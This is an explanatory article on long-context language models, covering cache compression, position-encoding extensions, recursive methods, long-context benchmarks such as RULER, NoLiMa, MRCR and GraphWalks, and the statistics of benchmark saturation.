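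By September 2026, DeepSeek had reduced the cache to 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than its first model needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that only 4 of the new model's 40 layers produce long-range keys and values. Most of the others reuse them, and the cache stores each number in 4 bits. The cache for a million tokens now takes up 0.9 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the most recent text. Lengthening the input from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. DeepSeek also keeps the long-range cache for at least 72 hours, so a second question about the same file doesn't require processing the file again.

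These savings carry some risk. *UNIQUE* distinguishes methods that discard or merge tokens, permanently losing the original information, from sparse attention proper, which keeps every token and selects afresh for each query. DeepSeek's models do both. In the contract file, the words "Effective Date" on page 40 should make it easy for an indexer to find the definition on page 3. But nothing on page 40 points to the delivery ban in a different contract on page 900, so selection by relevance could miss that clause unless something else in the model's reasoning brings it up.

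### Keeping track of position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs some way to mark where each token is. LLaMA and many later models use rotary position encoding, which treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, each pair being a point on a plane. For a token at position *m*, the model rotates pair *j* by the angle *m* × *θ*ⱼ, where

*θ*ⱼ = 10000^(−2*j*/*d*)

When the model multiplies a query at position *m* by a key at position *n*, the rotations affect the result only through the distance *m* − *n*. If *d* is 128, there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every 6 tokens, which helps the model tell neighboring tokens apart, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. In training on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 14 degrees, so a longer input produces angles that did not occur in training.

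*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured the damage from longer inputs by perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The smallest LLaMA model had a perplexity of 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, no better than an untrained model. More than 10,000 steps of ordinary training on longer text extended the usable window only to 2,560 tokens.

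Their solution was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If *L* is the trained length and *L*′ the desired one, the model treats position *m* as

*m* × *L* / *L*′

To extend a model's context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, position interpolation divides every position by 16, so token 32,000 gets position 2,000 and token 32,001 gets position 2,000.0625. Models adapt much more easily to fractional positions within the range they were trained on than to positions outside it. After 1,000 training steps with the new positions, perplexity was 6.77 at 32,768 tokens and had risen only slightly at the original length, to 7.23.

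Squeezing every pair equally also makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, put the practical limit of this method at a factor of about 8, although Chen and colleagues had reported good perplexity at 16. Their own method, YaRN, leaves a pair alone if it turns more than 32 times within the trained length, squeezes it fully if it makes less than one turn, and squeezes it partly in between. For 64 pairs and a trained length of 4,096 tokens, YaRN leaves 21 pairs alone, squeezes 25 partly and squeezes 18 fully. It also multiplies the attention scores by a constant, about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension, which concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens this way with 600 training steps on passages of 64,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 later adopted YaRN, according to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context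 Large Language Model* (2025).

### Training on long texts

Stretching the position encoding lets a model run on long inputs, but the model still has to learn to connect distant passages. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, and there aren't many long documents. Even *War and Peace* would fit into a million tokens. Developers therefore do most of the training on shorter sequences and move to longer ones later. DeepSeek-V4 began with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million, with scientific papers and technical reports as favored sources of long text. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens.

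DeepSeek fills long sequences by packing short documents together, but it blocks attention between them, so they provide no practice at long-range connections. Even a real book provides less practice than its length suggests, because the last few paragraphs are usually enough to predict the next word. Synthetic tasks, such as the tapir-poem task, can make distant text essential. A program can generate the tapir-poem task at any length and check the answer, so it suits reinforcement learning.

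### Working without the whole input in view

A model can also answer questions about a long input without taking it all in at once. In retrieval, a search program picks out passages that seem relevant and puts only those in the context window. Compaction, which helped in the ARC-AGI-3 games, summarizes older material. It works well when a short set of rules can replace a long record of moves, but a summary of a contract might leave out a definition that matters later. A third approach keeps the input or the model's notes in files, which the model opens as needed.

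*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that extends the use of files. The software stores the input as a variable in a programming session and gives the model only the input's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the input or split it up. That code can call a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in other variables. The main model sees only the beginning of whatever its code prints, so thousands of intermediate results don't fill its window. It keeps writing code until it has stored a final answer. For the contract file, it could have a smaller model extract the goods and dates from each of the 5,000 clauses, then compare the dates with ordinary code.

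Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the pieces. GPT-5 accepted at most 272,000 tokens of input. One set of questions was about large collections of code, and another required combining facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. The "list" questions required classifying nearly every entry in a long list and adding up the results, and the "pairs" questions required examining nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100, with input lengths in tokens.

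| Method | Code (23,000–4.2 million) | Documents (6–11 million) | List (131,000) | Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 directly | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
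| Recursive model, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the code and document questions, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file, did slightly better than the recursive model with one level of calls. Recursion made a real difference on the pairs questions, where looking up a few passages isn't enough. But there were only 20 pairs questions and 50 list questions, so the 4-point lead over OpenCode on the list questions means little. Compaction was also at a disadvantage, because its summaries were written by GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to save money.

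With one level of calls, the recursive model answered a question about the 1,000 documents for $0.99 on average, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read them all. Some runs cost far more when the model struggled to find an answer. Extra levels of recursion lowered some models' scores. The open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the list questions fell from 48 with one level to 32 with three, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mistakes in its code that spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

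The method can help with long reasoning as well as long inputs. On a smaller version of LongCoT, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The score on chess problems rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but the score in mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, perhaps because a program can search chess positions more easily than it can break up a proof. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to work recursively on 64,000-token versions of a task like the tapir poems, it also improved on million-token versions.

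### From 2,048 tokens to a million

The table below gives context windows as developers announced or documented them. LLaMA's limit comes from Chen and colleagues at Meta, and GPT-4's comes from the ring attention paper. The entries from Claude 2.1 to Claude Sonnet 4 come from announcements that the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time. GPT-6 Astra's window comes from OpenAI's documentation, and the last figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

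| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLaMA | 2,048 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 |
| Late 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | 128,000 (1 million in limited preview) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million (public beta) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
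| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |

Apart from Llama 4 Scout, the largest windows in the table have stayed at about a million tokens since early 2024, but long inputs have become cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic charged twice as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4 prompts over 200,000 tokens. By March 2026, it charged no premium for long prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though OpenAI and Google still did for some of their models.

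The advertised window is partly a business decision. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that all its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it initially offered customers 200,000. The technical limits come from the memory available for the cache and the range of positions the model can handle, neither of which depends on how well it understands the text. The software around a model can impose a lower limit. In January 2025, Willison ran a version of Qwen2.5 with a million-token window on his own computer and gave it 63,014 tokens of code. The answer seemed to cover only the last file. He discovered that the hosting software had passed on only 2,048 tokens, its default limit.

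A model may not be able to do much with an input even when it receives all of it, as the next section describes. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on the pairs questions when the input filled just over a tenth of its limit.

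## How much of a long input can models use?

How much of a long input a model can use depends on the task, so researchers report an effective context length, which is the longest input at which a model still scores above a chosen threshold on a chosen test. This length tends to be shorter on harder tests.

### Finding one sentence

In November 2023, Greg Kamradt hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long text of Paul Graham's essays, then asked models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. He varied the length of the text and the position of the sentence to map where each model failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 128,000-token window, reliably found the sentence in texts of up to about 73,000 tokens. In longer texts, it often missed the sentence when Kamradt had placed it in the first half.

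Claude 2.1 scored only 27% on Anthropic's version of this "needle in a haystack" test. When Anthropic began the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", the score rose to 98%. The model could evidently find the sentence all along, but it tended not to base an answer on a remark that didn't belong in the text. Within months the test was useless for comparing the best models. In early 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99.7% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens.

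The position of the relevant information also mattered in more natural material. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 20 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that passage came first, 63.2% when it came last and 53.8% when it came tenth. When the passage came tenth, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory with no passages, even though the input was only about 4,000 tokens long.

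### Effective context length

*RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024), from Nvidia, extended the needle test to 13 generated tasks. Some have several needles or many decoys. Others involve finding the most frequent words in a list or answering questions about real passages. In one task, statements like these are scattered through irrelevant text:

- VAR X1 = 12345
- VAR X2 = X1
- VAR X3 = X2

The model has to list every variable whose value is 12345. Searching for the number turns up only X1. To find X3, the model must first find that X2 equals X1, so the task requires some multi-step reasoning as well as handling a long input.

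Hsieh and colleagues set their threshold at 85.6%, the score of Meta's small Llama 2 7B model on 4,000-token inputs. GPT-4 fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective length was 64,000 tokens, half its advertised window. Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 94.4% at 128,000, the longest input tested. Qin and colleagues summarize RULER's results as showing that most models' effective length rarely exceeds half the claimed length.

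A model's effective length depends heavily on the threshold. GPT-4 scored 95.2% at 16,000 tokens and 93.2% at 32,000, so with a threshold of 95% its effective length would have been 16,000. Someone summarizing news articles might accept a score of 85%, but a lawyer looking for contradictions probably wouldn't.

### Needles that share no words with the question

Kamradt's question and his needle both mentioned San Francisco. Attention is very good at connecting repeated words, so a model can pass such a test with little understanding of the text. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the repeated words. In one example, the needle is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden to find the right sentence.

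Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o did better than most, falling from 99.3% to 69.7%, but it kept at least 85% of its short-text score only up to 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its window.

These models are old now, but the weakness matters for the contract file. A clause that forbids "shipment" contradicts one that requires "delivery" even though the words differ, and a model that passes a needle test with matching words could still miss the conflict.

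### Several needles that look alike

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, is the tapir-poem task from Mai and Attia's comparison. Google researchers devised it in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version in 2025. In the hardest standard setting, the conversation contains the same request eight times, and the model might have to reproduce the sixth poem about tapirs. All eight poems fit the request equally well, so the model has to keep track of their order to find the right one.

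The score for each conversation is the similarity between the model's text and the right poem, from 0 to 100%. Copying one of the eight poems at random would score at least 12.5% on average, plus a little for any phrases the poems share.

The table gives average scores with eight needles. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, and those for the two older models come from CodingFleet, which credits them to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5.

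| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The score in the longest band rose from 36.6% for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, to 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September. The test therefore has almost no room to measure further improvement in OpenAI's next model.

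Small differences in these tables mean little. OpenAI's public version has only 100 conversations in each length band. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% on conversations of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and 87.5% on those of 128,000 to 256,000. The longer conversations are unlikely to have been easier, so the difference is probably noise.

Comparisons between companies are much less reliable than this table. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. CodingFleet lists 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 seems real, since AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also reports that the newer model got worse at retrieving several needles. But some of these scores are for inputs of about a million tokens, while OpenAI's include all inputs from 512,000 tokens up. Two models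 can also split the same conversation into different numbers of tokens. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort, which a customer using the default setting may not get.

The number of needles matters most. Towards AI's *TAI #183* reported that GPT-5.2 stayed near 100% on the four-needle version of MRCR up to 256,000 tokens. With eight needles, the same model scored 77.0% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's launch table.

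The leading models of late 2026 often have no long-context scores that can be compared. MRCR is the only test in the long-context section of OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, and the table has no MRCR scores for any Claude or Gemini model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also has only one test under "Long context", a programming test called ProgramBench.

### Following links

In GraphWalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, the input is a long list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. A tiny version might look like this:

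- a3f1 → 9c07
- a3f1 → 4be2
- 9c07 → e52b
- 4be2 → 71d0
- e52b → 4be2

A "parents" question might be which points link directly to 4be2. The model can find the answer, a3f1 and e52b, in one pass through the list. A breadth-first search (BFS) question might be which points are exactly two steps from a3f1. The model must first find that a3f1 leads to 9c07 and 4be2, then look up both of those to reach e52b and 71d0. The second step depends on the results of the first, and the random names give no other clue about which points to look up.

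The usual score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the points in the model's answer that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right points that it found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the answer has 10 points and the model lists 9 of them plus 3 wrong ones, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. An average of 80 therefore doesn't mean the model got 80% of the questions completely right.

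Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on parents questions, which require looking up direct links. On BFS questions, which require following several links in a row, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1 at the same lengths. Mythos 5 was thus close to the maximum score on parents questions even at the largest window, but both models had room to improve on BFS questions.

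The scores of other models are harder to compare. For inputs over 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* ranks Claude Mythos Preview first with 80.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. But *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, gives the same 80.0% for inputs from 256,000 to a million tokens, so the ranking may be comparing models on quite different input lengths. For inputs under 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* ranks GPT-5.2 first with 94.0%.

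A model that can run code could solve any GraphWalks question exactly with a short program. The test measures what a model can do with the text in its window, and in practice there would be little reason to rely on that ability for lists this regular. The test is more informative about text that a program can't easily parse, such as contract clauses that refer to one another, though the wording of real clauses gives clues that random names don't.

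### Counting everything

*Oolong* (Bertsch et al., 2025) is the source of the "list" questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with recursive models. A typical input is a list of thousands of short questions from different users, such as "What is the capital of Peru?" or "Who invented the zipper?" The model might have to determine whether more of them ask for a place or a person. The input doesn't give each question's category, so the model has to classify every line and keep count. Another part of the test uses transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with questions about details such as the number of dice rolls in an episode.

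The scope of such questions is close to 100%, compared with a fraction of 1% for a needle test. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025, scored below 50% on both parts. Neither of the 2026 tables from OpenAI and Anthropic described above includes such a test among its long-context results.

The difficulty comes partly from small errors adding up. A model that classifies 98% of the lines in a 3,000-line list correctly will put about 60 in the wrong category. Some of the mistakes will cancel out, but its count is still likely to be off. Oolong gives partial credit for numbers, multiplying the score by 0.75 for each unit of error, so a count off by 2 earns 0.56 and one off by 10 earns 0.06. A total off by 10 out of 1,500 would be good enough for many purposes, so a low score on these questions doesn't always mean that the answer is useless.

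### What makes a long question hard?

These tests differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences matter. Qin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences with LURCH, a set of 6,550 English questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They began with about 323,000 questions from 26 existing sources and kept those from 17. Nearly three quarters of the final questions come from three sources, which cover company financial reports, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers.

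For each question, they calculated scope (how much of the input is evidence), dispersion (how widely the evidence is spread) and reasoning depth.

Take an input of 100,000 tokens with three relevant passages of 200 tokens each, starting at tokens 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000. The evidence adds up to 600 tokens, so

scope = 600 / 100,000 = 0.6%

The distance from the start of the first passage to the end of the last is 80,200 tokens, so

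dispersion = (80,200 − 600) / (100,000 − 600) ≈ 0.80

The formula does not account for how the evidence is spread between the first and last passages. Moving the middle passage next to the first leaves dispersion at 0.80, even though the model then has to find only two places instead of three.

Some of the sources already marked the evidence for each answer. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out passages that might be relevant, and software expanded these to full paragraphs or tables. Gemini 3.7 Flash then had to answer each question from those passages alone, and Qin and colleagues kept the question only if all three of its attempts were right. This is a sensible check that the evidence is sufficient. It also means that a fairly small model could answer the questions kept from these sources when given only the relevant text, and that the filter mostly removed questions that are hard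 even with the evidence.

Qin and colleagues gave the full inputs to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, and averaged three answers per question from each model. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how the score changes with one property while holding the others fixed:

expected score = σ(*α*ₛ + *α*ₘ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃ + *β*₄*x*₄)

*x*₁ to *x*₄ are the logarithms of input length, scope, dispersion and depth, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. *α*ₛ adjusts for differences in difficulty between sources, and *α*ₘ for differences between models. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For scope, *β* is −0.21, so one standard deviation more scope would lower an expected score of 70% to about 65%.

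Higher values of all four properties were associated with lower scores. The table shows the predicted change in score when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same source.

| Property | Change in score (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
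| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

So the amount of evidence and the depth of the reasoning mattered about as much as length, at least over the range of lengths in this collection. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception for scope, with its score predicted to rise by 1.55 points. This could be because more evidence sometimes gives a model more chances to find what it needs, but we can't tell from the regression.

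Length also lowered scores more when the evidence was spread out. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered scores by 1.13 points on questions with low dispersion and 2.01 points on those with high dispersion. Scope had a similar effect, but the difference for depth was too uncertain to tell whether it did. Qin and colleagues say performance on dispersed evidence degrades "sharply" with length, which seems an overstatement for an extra loss of 0.88 points.

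Moderate difficulties can add up. Models scored 5.4 points below average on the 164 questions that were above the median for their source on all three properties but not in the top tenth on any. They did worst on questions in the top third for both dispersion and depth, scoring 8.0 points below average. But 62% of those questions came from SciTrek, whose questions involve counting and comparing facts across scientific papers. Without SciTrek, the extra loss from deep reasoning over dispersed evidence shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8.

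The three properties do predict difficulty, but only weakly. Adding them to a regression that already included the source, the model and the length reduced the prediction error by only 0.58%. Knowing a question's source reduced it by 4.51%, and knowing the length alone by 0.60%. Most of the variation in difficulty among long questions must therefore come from something else, such as the obscurity of the wording or the difficulty of each step.

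Reasoning depth is also difficult to measure. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each mapped the steps needed to answer every question, and they agreed exactly on the depth for 65.6% of them. Two people compared the maps for 40 questions. One preferred Gemini's map 14 times and GPT's 3 times, and the other preferred Gemini's twice and GPT's never, so Qin and colleagues used Gemini's throughout. Errors in the depth estimates would probably make depth look less important than it is.

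Finally, these results are associations. Nobody varied the depth of a question to measure the effect on the score, and questions that need more evidence may also be harder for other reasons. None of the four models was its developer's strongest, and no input exceeded 256,000 tokens, so the results may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra with a million tokens of input.

### Does length itself do harm?

To test whether length itself causes the losses, researchers have to lengthen the input and change nothing else. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to short math, programming and question-answering tasks that five models could handle. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could still recite the relevant parts word for word and the input was well within their advertised context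 windows.

Distraction by the added text can't fully explain the drop in performance. Du and colleagues replaced that text with blank space, and performance still fell. It also fell when they blocked the models' attention to the added tokens, so that only the relevant tokens could affect the answer. The only remaining difference from the short version was the position of the tokens. Models are trained on far more short texts than long ones, so unusual positions might impair their performance. The distance between the evidence and the question can't be the whole explanation, because performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question.

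One remedy was to have the model first copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from its copy, which turned a long task into a short one. This improved GPT-4o's score on RULER by up to 4%. The result makes it more plausible that today's reasoning models are less affected by long inputs, since they can copy out evidence in their chain of thought without being told to. Du and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o, so it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with current ones.

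More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. On a harder subset of NoLiMa, the score of OpenAI's o1 fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens, despite its long chain of thought. *CL-bench* (Dou et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn something from the input that they could not have learned in training, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and then apply it. Its inputs are mostly short compared with those in LURCH, but longer ones were generally harder. Higher reasoning effort improved GPT-5.1's results by about 6% on some kinds of task, including those based on experimental data, but it helped several other models little or made their results worse. Extra reasoning may not help a model that misread a rule early on, because the model can keep reasoning from the misreading.

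Models solved an average of 17.2% of CL-bench's 1,899 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion, and there are about 17 per task on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The low scores could therefore come from models that use most of what they read but seldom all of it.

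### Inputs that build up over time

In all of these tests, the model gets one long input and a question. In practice, long inputs often build up over months of conversation or hundreds of actions by an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task). The model then has to deal with information that is no longer true and with its own earlier mistakes.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, which tests models on long conversations. It has 100 generated conversations of up to 10 million tokens, about 15 of the lawyer's files. Each conversation comes with 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. Some questions require putting events in order or using the latest version of a fact that the user has changed. Others ask about something on which the user made contradictory statements, or something the user never mentioned, and the right response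 is to say so.

Models with million-token windows did worse as the conversations got longer, even with a search program to fetch old messages. No model in the comparison could take in 10 million tokens, so the longest conversations test the memory software as much as the model. Tavakoli and colleagues also built a system that combines a searchable record of the whole conversation, the most recent messages and running notes on important facts. It beat the best alternative by 3.5% to 12.69% on average, depending on the model, so better memory solves only part of the problem.

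*LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks where the amount they must read can grow while the instructions stay the same. For example, an agent might have to draw up an exam timetable from a university's course records and email, with more courses and messages added to make the task longer. This is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing unrelated tasks of different lengths, although the extra records can add relevant information as well as clutter. Agents generally became less reliable as the records grew, but better context management, such as clearing old tool results, recovered a substantial part of the loss. A LOCA-bench score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, as an ARC-AGI-3 score does.

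*AgentLongBench* (2026) tests models on recorded games in which an agent narrows down a hidden answer by asking questions and getting feedback. The records run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. Models were good at looking up a single fact in them but struggled to combine clues from different turns into an account of what was known at a given point. The best predictor of failure was the smallest number of tokens needed to answer the question, which is scope measured in tokens instead of as a share of the input. A few enormous tool results caused more trouble than a long exchange of short messages with the same total length, because more of each result was relevant, which raised this minimum.

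OpenAI has started to change how its coding agent, Codex, handles long sessions. Compaction can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed, so GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes that carry over when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. This resembles the system Tavakoli and colleagues built. The model still has to detect that something is missing before it searches, and a requirement from the first hour of a session may share no words with the code that breaks it.

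## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

GPT-6 Astra scores close to 100% on the eight-needle test, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. But a benchmark can also stop separating the best models while many of its tasks remain unsolved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. It has stagnated when their scores are indistinguishable but still well below that maximum.

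Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example in conference slides on the same work. Saturation usually doesn't end, but it isn't always bad. If the test was good, saturation may simply mean that models can now do the task.

### How large a gap has to be

The questions on a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers might have asked, so a model with a slightly higher score may just have had a luckier sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions, each marked right or wrong:

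SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error of a 96% score on 500 questions is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500), or about 0.9 percentage points. If a second model scores about the same on a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, about 1.24 points. Researchers usually accept a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. The gap therefore has to be about 2.4 points, or 12 questions, and a model at 96% has only 20 questions left to get right.

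A better model can still miss that threshold. If the true gap is 2.4 points, the measured gap will fall below it about half the time. It would take about 6,000 questions at this level to detect a true one-point gap in four out of five comparisons.

The comparison becomes much sharper when both models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. The standard error of the gap becomes

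√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. Suppose model A gets 480 of 500 questions right and model B gets 488, a gap of 1.6 points. On separate sets of questions, the gap would have to be about 2.2 points. Now suppose that they answered the same set, and that both missed 10 questions, A alone missed another 10, and B alone missed 2. The correlation is then about 0.63, the standard error falls to 0.69 points, and a gap of 1.35 points is enough. B's lead is now statistically significant. But this calculation needs each model's result on each question, which a table of average scores doesn't provide.

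A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 4 points. Pairing and averaging together reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

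Related questions make a test less precise than it looks. A model that misreads a passage may miss all ten questions about it, so those questions aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Long-context tests are especially prone to this. BEAM's 2,000 questions, for example, come from only 100 conversations.

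*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the 500-question test, the gap needed to tell two models apart would grow from 2.4 points to between 4 and 6, and even a perfect score would be barely distinguishable from 96%.

### How common is saturation?

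Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index from the same ingredients. They took the scores of the best model, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and calculated

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = *e*^(−*R*²)

where SE is the standard error of the gap. The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when it is large. They call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high".

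They also replaced *n* with √*n* in the standard error, so that benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions wouldn't appear nearly noise-free. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Since √500 is about 22.4, the standard error is 3.4 points, which gives *R* = 0.30 and *S* = 0.92.

The table shows five of their examples. The last column divides the same gap by the ordinary standard error, with *n* in place of √*n*.

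| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Saturation index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, chosen largely from developers' own reports, and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size, languages and answer format. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, including 14 with very high saturation.

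The order of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count of 29. LiveCodeBench is in the index's "high" group, even though its first and fifth models are still separable by the ordinary standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √*n* to *n*, the order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same group. Some extra caution is reasonable, because the errors reported for evaluations are often too small. The index measures only how tightly the top models cluster, so a high value can mean either that they are near the maximum score or that they have stalled below it. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, but its leaders score only about 79%.

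Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with the share rising from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included the other properties. The effect of size is partly due to how the index is calculated, because it uses a smaller standard error for tests with more questions.

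Hiding the test data made no detectable difference. Hidden questions should be harder to train on, but models can still get better at the kind of question a test contains. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't help either, and that result is more reliable because each group had about 30 benchmarks.

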